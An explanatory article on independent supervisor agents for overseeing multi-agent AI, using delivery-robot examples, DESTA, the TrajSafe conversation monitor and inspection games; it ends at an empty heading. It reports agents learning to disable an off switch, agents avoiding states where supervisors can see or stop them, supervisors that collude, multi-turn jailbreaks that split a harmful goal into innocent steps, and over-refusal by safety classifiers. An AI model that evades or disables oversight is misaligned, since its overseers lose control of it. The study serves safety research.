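# Independent supervisor agents with different interests as an oversight design for multi-agent AI systems

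## What a supervisor agent is and why it has its own reward

A supervisor agent is an AI agent that shares an environment with other AI agents and acts there to limit the harm they do. Papers also call it a safety agent, an auditor, a monitor or an overseer. The agents it oversees are its workers, and their task may be writing code, trading or driving. The supervisor has its own policy and its own reward, which depends on safety, not on how well the workers do their task. The principal is the person or organisation that sets up the system and chooses the agents' rewards. The protected party is whoever the supervisor should keep from harm.

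The design has roots in robotics, where engineers often put a safety mechanism between a learning controller and the machine it drives, and in the economics of law enforcement. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts from a 1968 paper in which the economist Gary Becker modeled offenders as weighing the gain from a crime against the chance of detection and the severity of the punishment. Later economists added that enforcers need incentives too, which makes a monitor an agent with its own interests.

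*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that errors that are tolerable in one AI agent can compound across a network of agents. A group can also develop dangerous capabilities or goals that nobody can ascribe to a single member. Even agents that are faithful to their own users can conflict if the users' interests diverge. According to *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025), engineers who build systems from large language models have responded by placing supervisory agents between the human operators and the worker agents. These supervisors evaluate the workers' outputs, flag anomalies and can suspend execution.

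A supervisor's powers vary with the design. It may replace a worker's action with a safer one. It may inspect what a worker has done and penalise it. It may set rules for a whole group, such as a speed limit or a list of permitted actions. Or it may respond only when a worker requests oversight, as in *The Oversight Game* (2025).

### Two delivery robots and a supervisor

Suppose a company runs two delivery robots in a town centre. Each robot is an agent: it observes the state of its surroundings and chooses an action. Its policy gives the probability of each action in every state. Its reward is a number it receives after each step, and training shifts the policy towards whatever collects more reward over time. The company rewards the robots for speed. It also installs a third agent, the supervisor, which loses 500 reward for every collision with a pedestrian. The supervisor can stop a robot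 that is about to drive fast over a crossing, but it loses 1 reward for each stop, which is called the intervention cost.

(Talk of what an agent gains or prefers is shorthand. Agarwal and colleagues count an agent as having an incentive towards a behaviour when the training signal raises the probability of that behaviour, whether or not the agent reasons about rewards.)

The standard model for such a setting is the Markov game, which goes back to work by Lloyd Shapley in 1953. It consists of a tuple (N, S, A, P, R, γ):

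- N is the set of agents: two robots and the supervisor.
- S is the set of states: where the robots and pedestrians are, and which parcels remain.
- A holds each agent's available actions: fast or slow for a robot, stop or let pass for the supervisor.
- P gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and what all three agents do.
- R holds a separate reward function Rᵢ for each agent i.
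- γ, the discount factor, makes later rewards count for less.

Agent i does well when the expected value of Rᵢ(s₀, a₀) + γRᵢ(s₁, a₁) + γ²Rᵢ(s₂, a₂) + … is high, where sₜ is the state at step t and aₜ is what all the agents do in it. The pedestrians are part of the states in S but are not among the agents in N, so they have no reward function in the model. An injury to them therefore affects no agent's behaviour unless the company includes it in some agent's reward.

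Some made-up figures show how the pieces interact. A slow robot never hits anyone. Each crossing counts as a separate event, with no discounting.

| | Crowded crossing | Quiet crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a fast robot hits someone | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Robot's reward if it passes fast | 10 | 10 |
| Robot's reward if it passes slowly | 6 | 6 |
| Robot's reward if the supervisor stops it | 5 | 5 |
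| Supervisor's expected reward from letting a fast robot pass | −5 | −0.5 |
| Supervisor's reward from stopping it | −1 | −1 |

The supervisor does best by stopping fast robots at crowded crossings and leaving them alone at quiet ones. The robots do best by driving slowly at crowded crossings, since a reward of 6 is higher than 5, and fast at quiet ones. These policies form an equilibrium because no agent gains by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs.

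This game has another equilibrium. If the supervisor's policy were to stop every fast robot everywhere, the robots would drive slowly everywhere, the supervisor would never have to stop one, and again nobody could gain by changing alone. The supervisor prefers this outcome because it gets 0 at quiet crossings instead of −0.5. But the outcome depends on a threat that the supervisor would do worse by carrying out. If a robot actually sped towards a quiet crossing, stopping it would lose the supervisor 1 and save it only 0.5. The supervisor therefore needs commitment, the ability to fix a policy in advance and keep to it after the workers have responded.

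### What makes the supervisor independent

An independent supervisor in this sense has its own policy, its own reward, no share in the workers' reward, and the power to act in the environment. The third condition is easy to overlook. Suppose the company gives the supervisor the robot's full reward on top of its own. At a crowded crossing, the supervisor now expects 10 − 5 = 5 from letting a fast robot pass and 5 − 1 = 4 from stopping it, so it lets the robot pass. A component can also be called a supervisor without being independent. *Stop Wasting Your Tokens* (2025) describes a language-model component named SupervisorAgent that watches the exchanges between agents, tools and memory. In one case study, it cut the number of steps by 43% and the token cost by over 70%. SupervisorAgent is built mainly for efficiency, so it serves the same end as the workers.

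A fixed safety filter meets a different subset of the conditions because it acts in the environment but has no reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) introduced a well-known version called the shield. Designers compute the shield from a safety specification, and it overwrites a worker's action if and only if the action is unsafe. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) treat such a filter as part of the environment, so it belongs to P in the tuple, while the supervisor belongs to N.

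This difference has advantages and drawbacks. Nobody can bribe a filter, and it has no incentive to neglect its work. But it cannot weigh the benefit of stopping a worker against the harm of stopping it, and a fixed filter does not adapt when the workers find a gap in it. Agarwal and colleagues address the second weakness by training their auditor as another policy, alongside the worker it checks. Some newer filters also learn, which blurs the line between filters and supervisors. *FAITH* (2026), for example, trains its filter from stored experience while the task policy is still changing. A learned filter is close to being a supervisor, and closer still if its training objective penalizes it for intervening.

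### Safety inside the worker's own reward

The main alternative to a second agent is to build safety into the worker. The usual formalism is the constrained Markov decision process, which Eitan Altman set out in 1999. It has one agent, with states, actions, transition probabilities, a reward r and a discount factor, and adds one or more cost functions c, each with a budget d. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) explains that the agent maximises its expected total reward while keeping each expected total cost within its budget.

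Suppose a robot passes 100 crossings a day, 20 of them crowded, and the cost is the number of collisions. If it drives fast everywhere, it can expect 0.2 collisions a day at the crowded crossings and 0.08 at the quiet ones, or 0.28 in total. If the company sets a budget of 0.18, the robot's best policy is to drive fast at all the quiet crossings and half of the crowded ones. This uses the whole budget, because the robot earns no reward for reducing collisions further.

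Many algorithms find such a policy by maximising r − λc, where λ is the weight on cost. They raise λ while the agent exceeds its budget and lower it while the agent is under budget. In the example, λ settles at 400, where a fast pass over a crowded crossing is worth 10 − 400 × 0.01 = 6, the same as a slow one. A cruder method fixes λ in advance, but Kushwaha and colleagues warn that such weights need tuning and do not guarantee that the agent respects the constraint.

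Suppose the company fixes the built-in penalty at 500 per collision, the same weight that a collision has in the supervisor's reward. Under both designs, robots then drive slowly over crowded crossings and fast over quiet ones. This changes when the company raises the reward for a fast pass from 10 to 14. For the robot with the built-in penalty, speeding over a crowded crossing now has an expected reward of 14 − 5 = 9, compared with 6 for going slowly, so it speeds. The separate supervisor still compares a loss of 5 with a loss of 1, so it still stops fast robots. *MC-CPO* (2026) describes the same failure of a built-in penalty in tutoring software that is rewarded for students' engagement and given a fixed penalty for harm to learning. When the engagement reward outweighs the penalty, gaming the engagement measure can remain the best policy.

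A constrained method that keeps adjusting λ would eventually reach the new value of 800 and return to its budget, so the example is a stronger objection to fixed penalties than to the constrained process. The constrained process faces narrower objections. According to *CSPO* (2026), standard updates to λ may overshoot and oscillate where cost is very sensitive to the policy. A budget on expected cost also still permits rare catastrophic failures, which Oh and colleagues regard as unacceptable in safety-critical systems.

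### The case for separation

The basic argument, as the pay rise illustrates, is that no single agent has to trade safety against task reward. *FAITH* argues that when one policy pursues both aims, each training update has to reconcile two competing directions, whereas a worker whose actions pass through a filter can learn from task reward alone. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Safety Editor Policy* (2022) likewise splits one hard learning problem into two easier ones, with one policy proposing useful actions and the other editing them for safety.

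The trade-off still exists. The supervisor in the example leaves fast robots alone at quiet crossings, which still means 0.08 expected collisions per robot per day. If the company raised the intervention cost from 1 to 6, the supervisor would also let fast robots over the crowded crossings, because 6 exceeds 5. But the trade-off now depends on the intervention cost and no longer shifts with the workers' rewards, which is an advantage for a principal that changes those rewards often.

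A separate supervisor is also practical because a principal can add it to existing workers without retraining them, as *DESTA* (Mguni, Islam and colleagues, 2023) did with a pretrained policy. One supervisor may also serve several tasks. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (Miret, 2020) trained a safe agent on a task-independent notion of safety so that it could guide workers on different tasks without further training, although the workers did train against it.

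The strongest theoretical support comes from Oh and colleagues, who proved that a worker trained behind a perfect safety filter, with no safety term in its own reward, can reach the same long-run return as the best safe policy. The filter changes an action only if it would take the system out of the largest set of states from which it can avoid failure forever. Their experiments in Safety Gymnasium, a simulated benchmark, produced no safety violations during training. The theorem assumes that the perfect filter exists and that training starts in a safe state. A supervisor that learns from reward is only an approximation of such a filter, and it has an incentive to intervene less because intervening lowers its reward.

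### The case against separation

A worker that relies on a supervisor for safety may learn little about danger. *RECREG* (2026) warns that if an override mechanism wrongly lets unsafe actions through early in training, the worker can get stuck proposing unsafe actions that earn high rewards. To prevent this, *RECREG* makes the worker's learning rule sensitive to safety, which gives up some of the separation between worker and supervisor.

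*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) measured the effect in a snake video game by running trained agents for 1,000 games with the shield switched off. Agents trained without a shield outperformed all those trained with one, even those that had received a penalty of 100 for each blocked action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) also found that agents rely too much on a shield for designers to remove it suddenly, and proposed fading it out. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), however, argues that a worker trained with its filter learns to avoid needless overrides, as long as the same filter stays in place at deployment. These results suggest that a principal who trains workers behind a supervisor should not expect to remove it later.

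The supervisor can also be misaligned. If its reward includes no intervention cost, permanently stopping the robots at every crossing scores as well as any other policy, because it prevents all collisions, even though no parcels are delivered. Only the intervention cost gives a supervisor with no stake in the task a reason to let it go ahead, so a cost set too low leads it to stop the robots too often, and one set too high leads it to step in too rarely. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, allow from the start for a biased monitor. With language models, the problem may go beyond the reward. Bisconti and colleagues note that supervisory models are built on the same foundations as the models they watch and can inherit their biases, and that several supervisors may fail together or collude.

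Finally, separate rewards can lead to conflict. A robot rewarded for speed benefits from using a street that the supervisor cannot see, while a supervisor rewarded for safety benefits from stopping robots whenever its view is poor. Neither agent's reward includes the other's losses, and training can make each better at increasing its own reward at the other's expense.

### The principal and the protected party

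Formal models usually separate what the principal values from what the agents earn. In a toy example, Agarwal and colleagues assign the principal a value of −1.0 for an error the auditor misses and −0.3 for a false alarm, and treat the agents' rewards only as a way to steer behaviour towards what the principal values. Bergemann and colleagues give the human one payoff function and each AI agent another. In both models, the human who designs the rewards is also the one whose interests count, much as when a firm uses a supervisor to guard its own database.

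Suppose a collision costs the delivery company 200 in compensation and does the pedestrian 1,000 in harm, and a fast pass earns the company the same extra 4 that it originally earned the robot. At a crowded crossing, the company expects to pay 2 in compensation for that gain of 4, so it would rather the supervisor let the robot through. The pedestrians gain nothing from speed, and they expect to lose 10 at a crowded crossing and 1 even at a quiet one.

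The company sets the rewards. If it cut the supervisor's loss per collision from 500 to 80, the supervisor would lose 0.8 on average by letting a fast robot over a crowded crossing and 1 by stopping it, so it would let the robot pass. It would then be serving its principal faithfully without protecting the people it was meant to protect. Liability can partly fix this. If the company had to pay the full 1,000 for each collision, it too would want fast robots stopped at crowded crossings. It would still want them let through at quiet ones, where it would gain 4 and pay 1 on average.

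## Supervisors that override or redirect an agent's actions

The delivery company's supervisor can only stop a robot, and each crossing is a separate event. But in most settings, a supervisor must learn both when to take over and what to do in the worker's place, and an action may cause harm many steps later. Mguni and colleagues designed the Distributive Exploration Safety Training Algorithm (DESTA) for this case, publishing it in 2021 and revising it in 2023.

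### DESTA step by step

DESTA trains two agents in one environment. The Task Agent is the worker and the Safety Agent is the supervisor. Each step runs as follows:

1. The worker proposes an action, which it draws from the probabilities that its policy gives for the current state.
2. The supervisor selects the action it would take itself. Its policy is deterministic, so random exploration stops whenever it is in control.
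3. A separate part of the supervisor, the intervention policy, outputs 0 or 1.
4. On a 0, the worker's action goes ahead. On a 1, the supervisor's action replaces it and the worker's proposal has no effect.
5. The environment returns a task reward and a safety cost for the action that ran, and DESTA stores the result for training.

The worker has no say in this, unlike in *The Oversight Game*, where it chooses whether to defer to a human. In the published algorithm, the intervention policy receives only the state, not the worker's proposed action, so it has to learn from experience what the worker tends to do in each state. If someone replaces the worker with one that behaves differently, the supervisor's decisions will be out of date until it has trained with the new worker.

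Let xₜ be the action that runs at step t, and let Iₜ be 1 if the supervisor intervenes at that step and 0 if it does not. The two agents maximise the expected values of different sums:

- Worker: the sum over t of γᵗ × R(sₜ, xₜ)
- Supervisor: the sum over t of γᵗ × (−L(sₜ, xₜ) − c × Iₜ)

R is the task reward and L measures safety violations. In the simplest case, L is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere. The intervention cost c is always positive and appears only in the supervisor's sum. The worker therefore receives no direct penalty for causing a violation or triggering an intervention, and the supervisor receives no reward when the worker completes its task.

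The supervisor should intervene when

(expected loss if the worker acts) − (expected loss if the supervisor acts) > c.

Both losses cover the present step and all later ones, with discounting. Suppose a delivery robot reaches a junction where the shorter street runs past a school at closing time. Nothing can go wrong at the junction itself, but the supervisor expects a later loss of 3.0 if the robot takes the shorter street and 0.5 if it redirects the robot to the longer one. Intervening therefore reduces the expected loss by 2.5. The supervisor intervenes if c is 2.0, because c is less than that reduction, but not if c is 3.0.

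The expected loss from letting the worker act also has to account for later chances to intervene. Suppose c is 2.0 and the supervisor could wait and stop the robot at the school gate, reducing the remaining expected loss to 0.4. Ignoring discounting, the total expected loss from waiting is 2.4, slightly less than the 2.5 from taking over at the junction, so a supervisor that follows the rule correctly would wait.

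*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) also bases interventions on a comparison of this kind. Its algorithm, SAILR, uses advantage functions, which measure how much better or worse an action is than what a reference policy would do in the same state. SAILR is designed to keep the worker safe throughout training. DESTA is also designed to reduce violations during training, but its supervisor starts with no information about which states are unsafe, so it needs to see some violations before it can learn to prevent them.

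### What the convergence theorems assume

Mguni and colleagues prove three convergence results about the supervisor. The first shows that, for any fixed worker policy, a repeated calculation converges to the best value the supervisor can achieve. Each round compares the values of intervening and not intervening, keeps the higher, and multiplies the remaining error by at most γ. Their experiments use a γ of 0.99, at which an initial error of 100 would fall below 1 within 459 rounds.

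The second result extends this to a supervisor that learns from experience using a variant of Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action in each state. The third covers a supervisor that approximates those values with a weighted sum of fixed features. Its estimates converge, and their final error is at most (1 − γ²)^(−1/2) times the smallest error such a sum could achieve, or about 7 times when γ is 0.99.

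The proofs assume that rewards do not grow too fast as states become extreme, and that the process is stationary and ergodic, meaning roughly that its statistics stay the same over time and that one long run is representative. A worker that is still learning breaks the stationarity assumption because its changing policy changes those statistics. The theorems hold the worker fixed, although the paper describes its theory as showing that DESTA converges to an optimal solution of the whole system. They therefore support adding a supervisor to an already trained worker better than they support training the two together.

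The practical algorithm also departs from the theory by training the intervention policy as a separate network. Mguni and colleagues made this change because they found that learning the values and the intervention policy at the same time was unstable when the policy came from comparing values directly. DESTA trains all three of its networks, one for the worker and two for the supervisor, with soft actor-critic (SAC), a common method for training agents from stored experience.

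### The experiments

The baselines were three general-purpose algorithms (SAC on its own, PPO, and TRPO) and three methods for the constrained Markov decision process (Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO, and Constrained Policy Optimization, or CPO).

In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft must land on a pad between two flags. The game has no standard definition of a safety violation, so Mguni and colleagues counted one whenever the craft drifted beyond a fixed horizontal distance from the centre. They set c at 0.5, trained each algorithm for 100,000 steps with five random seeds, and ran 32 test episodes after every 1,000 steps. Of all the methods, DESTA had the highest score and the lowest safety cost, as well as the lowest cost per step during training. The paper shows these results as learning curves and doesn't tabulate final scores.

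Frozen Lake is a grid on which the agent must reach a goal worth 100. Each visit to an unsafe square loses 1, and each visit to a dangerous square adds a safety cost of 10. The reward signal was noisy, so the agent received the reward on a square only 70% of the time. From the starting square, the agent could reach the goal by going right or down, but going down led into danger. Over 1,000 training episodes, the supervisor intervened most near the start, where it pushed the agent to the right. DESTA solved the task faster than the baselines and with the lowest safety cost.

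A third test, Shortest Safe Route, tested planning alone. The agent travelled through a one-way network to a goal worth 100, losing 5 per step. The shortest path crossed a zone where each node had a 50% chance of a penalty of 100, and the best safe route earned 70. DESTA found that route sooner than any baseline, while other methods kept crossing the unsafe zone. DESTA also succeeded when the worker followed Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm and when it was a SAC agent trained only on task reward.

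These are small simulated problems, and the baselines date from roughly 2015 to 2018, so the results provide little evidence of how DESTA would rank today. The penalty for intervening, c, was also small. In Frozen Lake, it was 0.1, compared with 10 for entering a dangerous square, so an intervention was worthwhile if it reduced the chance of one such visit by more than 1 percentage point. The paper lists a single value of c for each environment, so it is unclear how quickly safety falls as c increases.

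### Whether the worker comes to rely on being rescued

When the supervisor takes over, DESTA credits the worker with the task reward from the supervisor's action. This can encourage recklessness if that reward is higher than the worker would earn by being careful. At the crowded crossing, a robot that took the supervisor into account slowed down, because being stopped earned it 5 and driving slowly earned it 6. Suppose the company installs a more skilful supervisor, which steers a speeding robot through a gap in the crowd, so that the robot earns 7. The robot now earns more by driving fast and waiting to be rescued than by driving slowly. The supervisor loses 1 at each rescue, but this doesn't reduce the robot's reward.

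Whether a worker resists overrides also depends on how it learns. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied agents whose chosen actions could be replaced before they ran. Some learning rules produce an agent that behaves as if its choices are always carried out. Others produce an agent that treats overrides as part of its environment and avoids them when they lower its reward. In one small grid world, a supervisor could halt the agent unless the agent first disabled an off switch. Agents whose learning rules ignored overrides left the switch alone, while agents whose rules accounted for overrides disabled it.

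An agent that does not account for overrides is not always safer. In another grid world, drinking whisky gave the agent a small reward but made many of its later moves random. The agents that had left the off switch alone drank the whisky because they did not account for later changes to their actions. The agents that had disabled the switch avoided the whisky.

DESTA's worker is probably closer to an agent that ignores overrides. DESTA stores the action that ran rather than the one the worker proposed, and SAC estimates future reward as if the worker's own policy will choose the next action. Langlois and Everitt proved that, for simple learners that keep a separate estimate for every state and action, this combination leads to a policy that would be optimal without overrides. The proof requires the learner to keep experiencing every action in every state, which a supervisor that blocks some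 actions may prevent. The result is therefore only suggestive for DESTA, but it casts doubt on Mguni and colleagues' claim that each agent learns to respond to the other.

At the crowded crossing, the two ways of learning and the two supervisors lead to these policies:

| | The override leaves the robot with 5 | The override leaves the robot with 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot ignores overrides | Drives fast, and the supervisor stops it every time | Drives fast, and the supervisor steers it every time |
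| Robot takes overrides fully into account | Drives slowly | Drives fast and benefits from the rescue |

The robot learns to cross slowly in only one of the four cases. In the other three, it would keep speeding over crowded crossings if the company later removed the supervisor. A robot can therefore depend on its supervisor without aiming to be rescued, because it has had no reason to learn caution. After training, Mguni and colleagues measured safety with the supervisor still in place, so their results do not show how the worker behaves alone. The snake agents performed worse once their shield was off, which suggests that the dependence can be substantial.

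One remedy is to penalize the worker for each override. With the skilful supervisor, any penalty above 1 makes driving slowly the better choice for a robot that takes overrides into account. DESTA's worker, however, learns from stored experience that contains the supervisor's action. If the company subtracted the penalty from the stored reward, training would lower the worker's estimate of the safe action's value and leave its estimate for driving fast unchanged, so the penalty has to apply to the action the worker proposed.

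A charge also gives the worker more reason to stay out of the supervisor's reach. According to *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), agents may link interruptions to particular states and deliberately avoid them. The problem grows with several agents, because each can also learn from interruptions of the others. If the supervisor often stops one delivery robot on the high street and the robot behind it loses time too, both may learn to avoid that street. This is harmless if the street is dangerous, but if the supervisor stops robots there only because its cameras are best there, the robots will have moved to streets it sees less well.

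### TrajSafe: a trained monitor for conversations

A supervisor of language models faces a similar timing problem, because a user can split a harmful project into steps that each look acceptable. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (Guo, Xu and Ritter, 2026) measured this with simulated users. The assistant Llama-3.1-8B produced harmful output in 9.8% of cases when the user stated the whole harmful goal in one message, and in 86.4% when the user spread it over several turns. For GPT-5-mini, the rate rose from 0% to 14.4%.

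TrajSafe is a small language model, with 3 billion parameters, that monitors the conversation and can advise the assistant before each reply. At each turn, it either passes, which leaves the assistant to answer normally, or adds an instruction to the assistant's context. Its eleven kinds of intervention range from adding a safety caveat to telling the assistant to refuse. Others include asking about the user's purpose and steering towards a safer goal. TrajSafe redirects the assistant but doesn't write the reply itself, so the method works only as well as the assistant follows instructions.

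TrajSafe has a trained reward of its own. At the end of each training conversation it receives

0.5 × (1 − h) + 0.5 × s,

where h is a harm score between 0 and 1 from an automated classifier and s measures how well the monitor rationed its interventions. During training, each simulated user has a label, benign or malicious, which affects the reward but which the monitor never sees. With a benign user, s is 1 if the monitor stays silent and at most 0.3 if it intervenes at all. With a malicious user, s is 0 for complete silence and 1 for one or two interventions, and it falls by 0.3 for each further one.

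In a five-turn conversation with a malicious user, the monitor receives a reward of 0.05 if it stays silent and h is 0.9. It receives 0.95 if it intervenes twice and h drops to 0.1, but only about 0.53 if it intervenes at every turn and h drops to 0.05. A third intervention carries a penalty of 0.15, so it increases the monitor's reward only if it lowers h by more than 0.3. This penalty plays the role of c in DESTA, except that it doesn't apply to the first two interventions against a malicious user.

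TrajSafe's training also differs from DESTA's by rewarding the monitor partly for recognising bad intent, whether or not its advice changes the outcome. If a malicious user asks for help and the assistant would have refused unaided, the monitor receives 0.5 for staying silent and 1 for intervening once. DESTA's supervisor would have no reason to intervene in that case because it would prevent no loss.

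Guo and colleagues first fine-tuned the monitor on examples to teach it the available interventions, then trained it by reinforcement learning on 250 malicious and 250 benign scenarios. From each point in a conversation, the training procedure tried two alternative pieces of advice and continued the conversation from each to see the outcome. The assistant and the simulated user were frozen throughout, so the assistant could not learn to rely on the monitor. Its policy was fixed, like the worker's in DESTA's theorems.

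The test used 132 malicious and 146 benign scenarios that the monitor had not seen. Each cell in the table shows the share of malicious conversations with harmful output, followed by the share of benign conversations in which the assistant needlessly refused.

| Safeguard | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4% / 8.9% | 42.4% / 21.2% | 14.4% / 12.3% |
| GPT-oss-safeguard, a classifier that screens user messages | 29.5% / 55.5% | 14.4% / 62.3% | 6.1% / 53.4% |
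| Monitor that follows a prompt, with no training | 54.5% / 34.2% | 22.0% / 43.2% | 9.8% / 26.7% |
| Monitor after fine-tuning on examples only | 40.9% / 15.1% | 15.9% / 25.3% | 5.3% / 18.5% |
| TrajSafe | 9.8% / 11.6% | 0.8% / 21.9% | 0.8% / 15.1% |

A figure of 0.8% is one conversation out of 132. The comparison with the other two monitors is the most informative for supervisor design because all three take part in the conversation in the same way. The untrained monitor intervened in 94% to 96% of turns with benign users, while TrajSafe intervened in about 5%. Reinforcement learning accounts for most of the improvement over the fine-tuned monitor, but the branching procedure also contributed. With Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary reinforcement learning without branching still left 20.5% of conversations harmful.

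TrajSafe also gives some support to handling safety in a model separate from the worker. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Qwen3-4B scored 72.1% alone and 71.9% with the monitor, while a version with safety training in its own weights scored 63.1%. The monitor still intervened on about one in eight MMLU questions, all of them harmless, and the resulting errors were concentrated in law and medicine. It sometimes treated an exam question about a patient as a real consultation and advised the assistant to recommend a specialist. The monitor added 34% to the response time per turn, compared with 90% for the classifier.

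One classifier scored harm in training and another in testing, which makes it less likely that TrajSafe merely learned to satisfy one of them. On scenarios from AgentHarm, an independent benchmark, TrajSafe reduced the share of harmful conversations from 73.1% to 15.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. But both classifiers are automated, and the malicious users were language models following written plans. Guo and colleagues note that real adversaries may adapt to the monitor and that they tested only text conversations within a single session. An assistant that uses tools can do harm between messages, so TrajSafe would have to act at more points to prevent it.

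### SupervisorAgent: redirection without a trained reward

SupervisorAgent, the efficiency component from *Stop Wasting Your Tokens*, does act at such points. Using a language model to check every interaction would be expensive, so a simple rule-based filter calls the supervisor when it detects an explicit error, repetitive behaviour such as scrolling down a web page again and again, or an overly long tool output.

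When the filter flags an interaction, a language model reads the overall task, the agent's own task and its recent steps. It can then approve what the agent is doing, add a hint, replace the information the agent has just received with a corrected version, or call another agent to verify a fact. SupervisorAgent mostly changes what the agent reads, unlike DESTA, which changes its actions. An agent that receives a rewritten tool output no longer has the original to check it against, which gives the supervisor considerable power.

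SupervisorAgent has no trained reward of its own. Its behaviour comes from hand-written rules, prompts and the general-purpose model that runs it, so there is no penalty for intervening that a principal could adjust. Its main measure of success is the number of tokens used (the units of text that a language model processes and users pay for). On GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for general-purpose assistants, it reduced average use from about 528,000 to 371,000 tokens per task, or 29.7%. This figure includes the supervisor's own tokens, about 15% of the total. The overall success rate stayed at 50.9%, although it fell slightly on medium tasks and rose on the hardest ones.

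The results on five other benchmarks were mixed. On the AIME mathematics competition, the success rate rose from 30.0% to 36.7% with 18.9% fewer tokens. On MBPP, a set of programming problems, and DROP, a reading test, token use fell but scores also dropped by about 1.3 points each. The paper attributes some losses to the supervisor cutting too much from long texts. For example, an agent can use web-page code that looks like clutter to tell where it is on a page or whether the text continues.

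Switching off the shortening of long outputs lowered the token saving on GAIA from 29.7% to 16.0%, while switching off error correction instead lowered the success rate from 50.9% to 47.9%. The researchers did not measure harm to anyone outside the system in these tests. The paper proposes a learned filter as future work, but rewarding that filter for saved tokens would give it an incentive to skip checks. A principal using the design for safety would need to base the reward on harm prevented and treat token use as part of the burden of intervening.

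## Supervisors that inspect and penalise

An override only helps if the supervisor can act before the harm happens. When a worker acts too quickly for that, or checking an action takes longer than the action itself, the supervisor can inspect the action afterwards and penalise any violation it finds. The penalty gives the worker a reason to comply in future. But checking every action usually takes too many resources, so the supervisor has to choose how often to inspect, and workers can adapt to that choice.

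### The inspection game

The standard model of this problem is the inspection game. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) reports that game theorists developed it from the 1960s onwards to study how the United States and the Soviet Union could verify arms control agreements. Later work applied it to tax, accounting and environmental inspections.

Suppose the delivery robots can save time by cutting across a pedestrian square, which the company forbids. The supervisor can check the log of any trip, and a check always reveals a shortcut. Four numbers describe the game:

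- g = 2 is the robot's gain from a shortcut.
- p = 8 is the penalty it pays if the supervisor catches it.
- k = 1 is the supervisor's cost of an inspection.
- r = 4 is the supervisor's reward for a catch.

Each cell gives the robot's reward, then the supervisor's.

| | Supervisor inspects | Supervisor does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Robot takes the shortcut | −6, 3 | 2, 0 |
| Robot complies | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

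No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the robot always complies, the supervisor does best by never inspecting, and then the robot does best by taking the shortcut. That makes inspecting worthwhile, which makes complying worthwhile again. The only equilibrium is a mixed one, in which both agents choose at random.

Let x be the probability that the robot takes the shortcut and y the probability that the supervisor inspects. The supervisor earns xr − k on average if it inspects and 0 if it does not. It will only randomise if these are equal, so

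x = k/r = 1/4.

The robot earns g − yp on average from a shortcut and 0 from complying. It too will only randomise if these are equal, so

y = g/p = 2/8 = 1/4.

The robot therefore takes the shortcut on 25% of trips and the supervisor inspects 25% of trips. The formulas hold as long as the penalty exceeds the gain and the catch reward exceeds the inspection cost. Each agent's behaviour depends on the other agent's rewards, which has odd consequences when the company changes one of the numbers:

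| | Violations | Inspections | Undetected violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 25% | 25% | 18.75% |
| Penalty doubled to 16 | 25% | 12.5% | 21.9% |
| Catch reward raised to 10 | 10% | 25% | 7.5% |
| Inspection cost halved to 0.5 | 12.5% | 25% | 9.4% |
| Inspections miss half of all violations | 50% | 50% | 37.5% |

Doubling the penalty at first makes shortcuts unattractive. But once the robots take fewer of them, inspecting is no longer worthwhile for the supervisor, so it inspects less often until shortcuts are as tempting as before. The robots end up violating the rule just as often, and the supervisor catches fewer violations.

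In this model, the supervisor's reward for catching violations sets the level of harm. A principal who works with AI agents can raise this reward at no direct cost, because it is a number in a training process rather than a salary. Raising it to 1,000 would cut violations to 0.1%, but it could also encourage unwanted behaviour.

### Tsebelis and his critics

The political scientist George Tsebelis brought this argument into the study of crime in 1989. Becker's model treats the chance of detection as fixed, so a heavier punishment always makes crime less attractive. Tsebelis replied that the police also respond to incentives. He called ignoring this the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, since it treats an opponent who reacts as if it were part of nature. He titled a 1990 paper *Penalty Has No Impact on Crime*. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their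 Strategic Decision-Making*, point out that the argument could explain why field studies disagree about whether harsher punishment reduces crime.

William Bianco objected in 1990 that the two sides usually meet more than once. They could reach a tacit deal in which the offender stops offending and the inspector stops inspecting, and Bianco argued that a higher penalty makes such a deal easier to sustain. Tsebelis thought these deals unrealistic, and Rauhut and Junker agree, except perhaps in small towns with few police officers. A supervisor that meets the same few workers thousands of times resembles a police officer in such a town, so the objection may matter more for AI agents than for crime. But the worker still needs a reason to keep the deal. With the rewards above, a robot that complies gets 0 whether or not the supervisor inspects it. It could break the deal once, gain 2, and go back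 to complying without losing anything, even if the supervisor started inspecting again. The threat of more inspections could deter the robot only if inspections also put a complying robot at a disadvantage, such as by delaying it.

The result also depends on who receives the penalty. In the model of Kolokoltsov and colleagues, the inspector keeps the fine and loses an amount equal to the offender's profit whenever an offender escapes. The violation rate is then the inspection cost divided by the sum of that profit and the fine, and divided again by the chance that an inspection succeeds. A profit of 2 and a fine of 6 match the robot's numbers, because a robot that loses both is 8 worse off than one that escapes. With an inspection cost of 1 and inspections that never fail, the violation rate is 1/8, or 12.5%. Doubling the total penalty to 16 halves the rate to 6.25%, because the penalty is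 part of the supervisor's reward.

### Experiments with people

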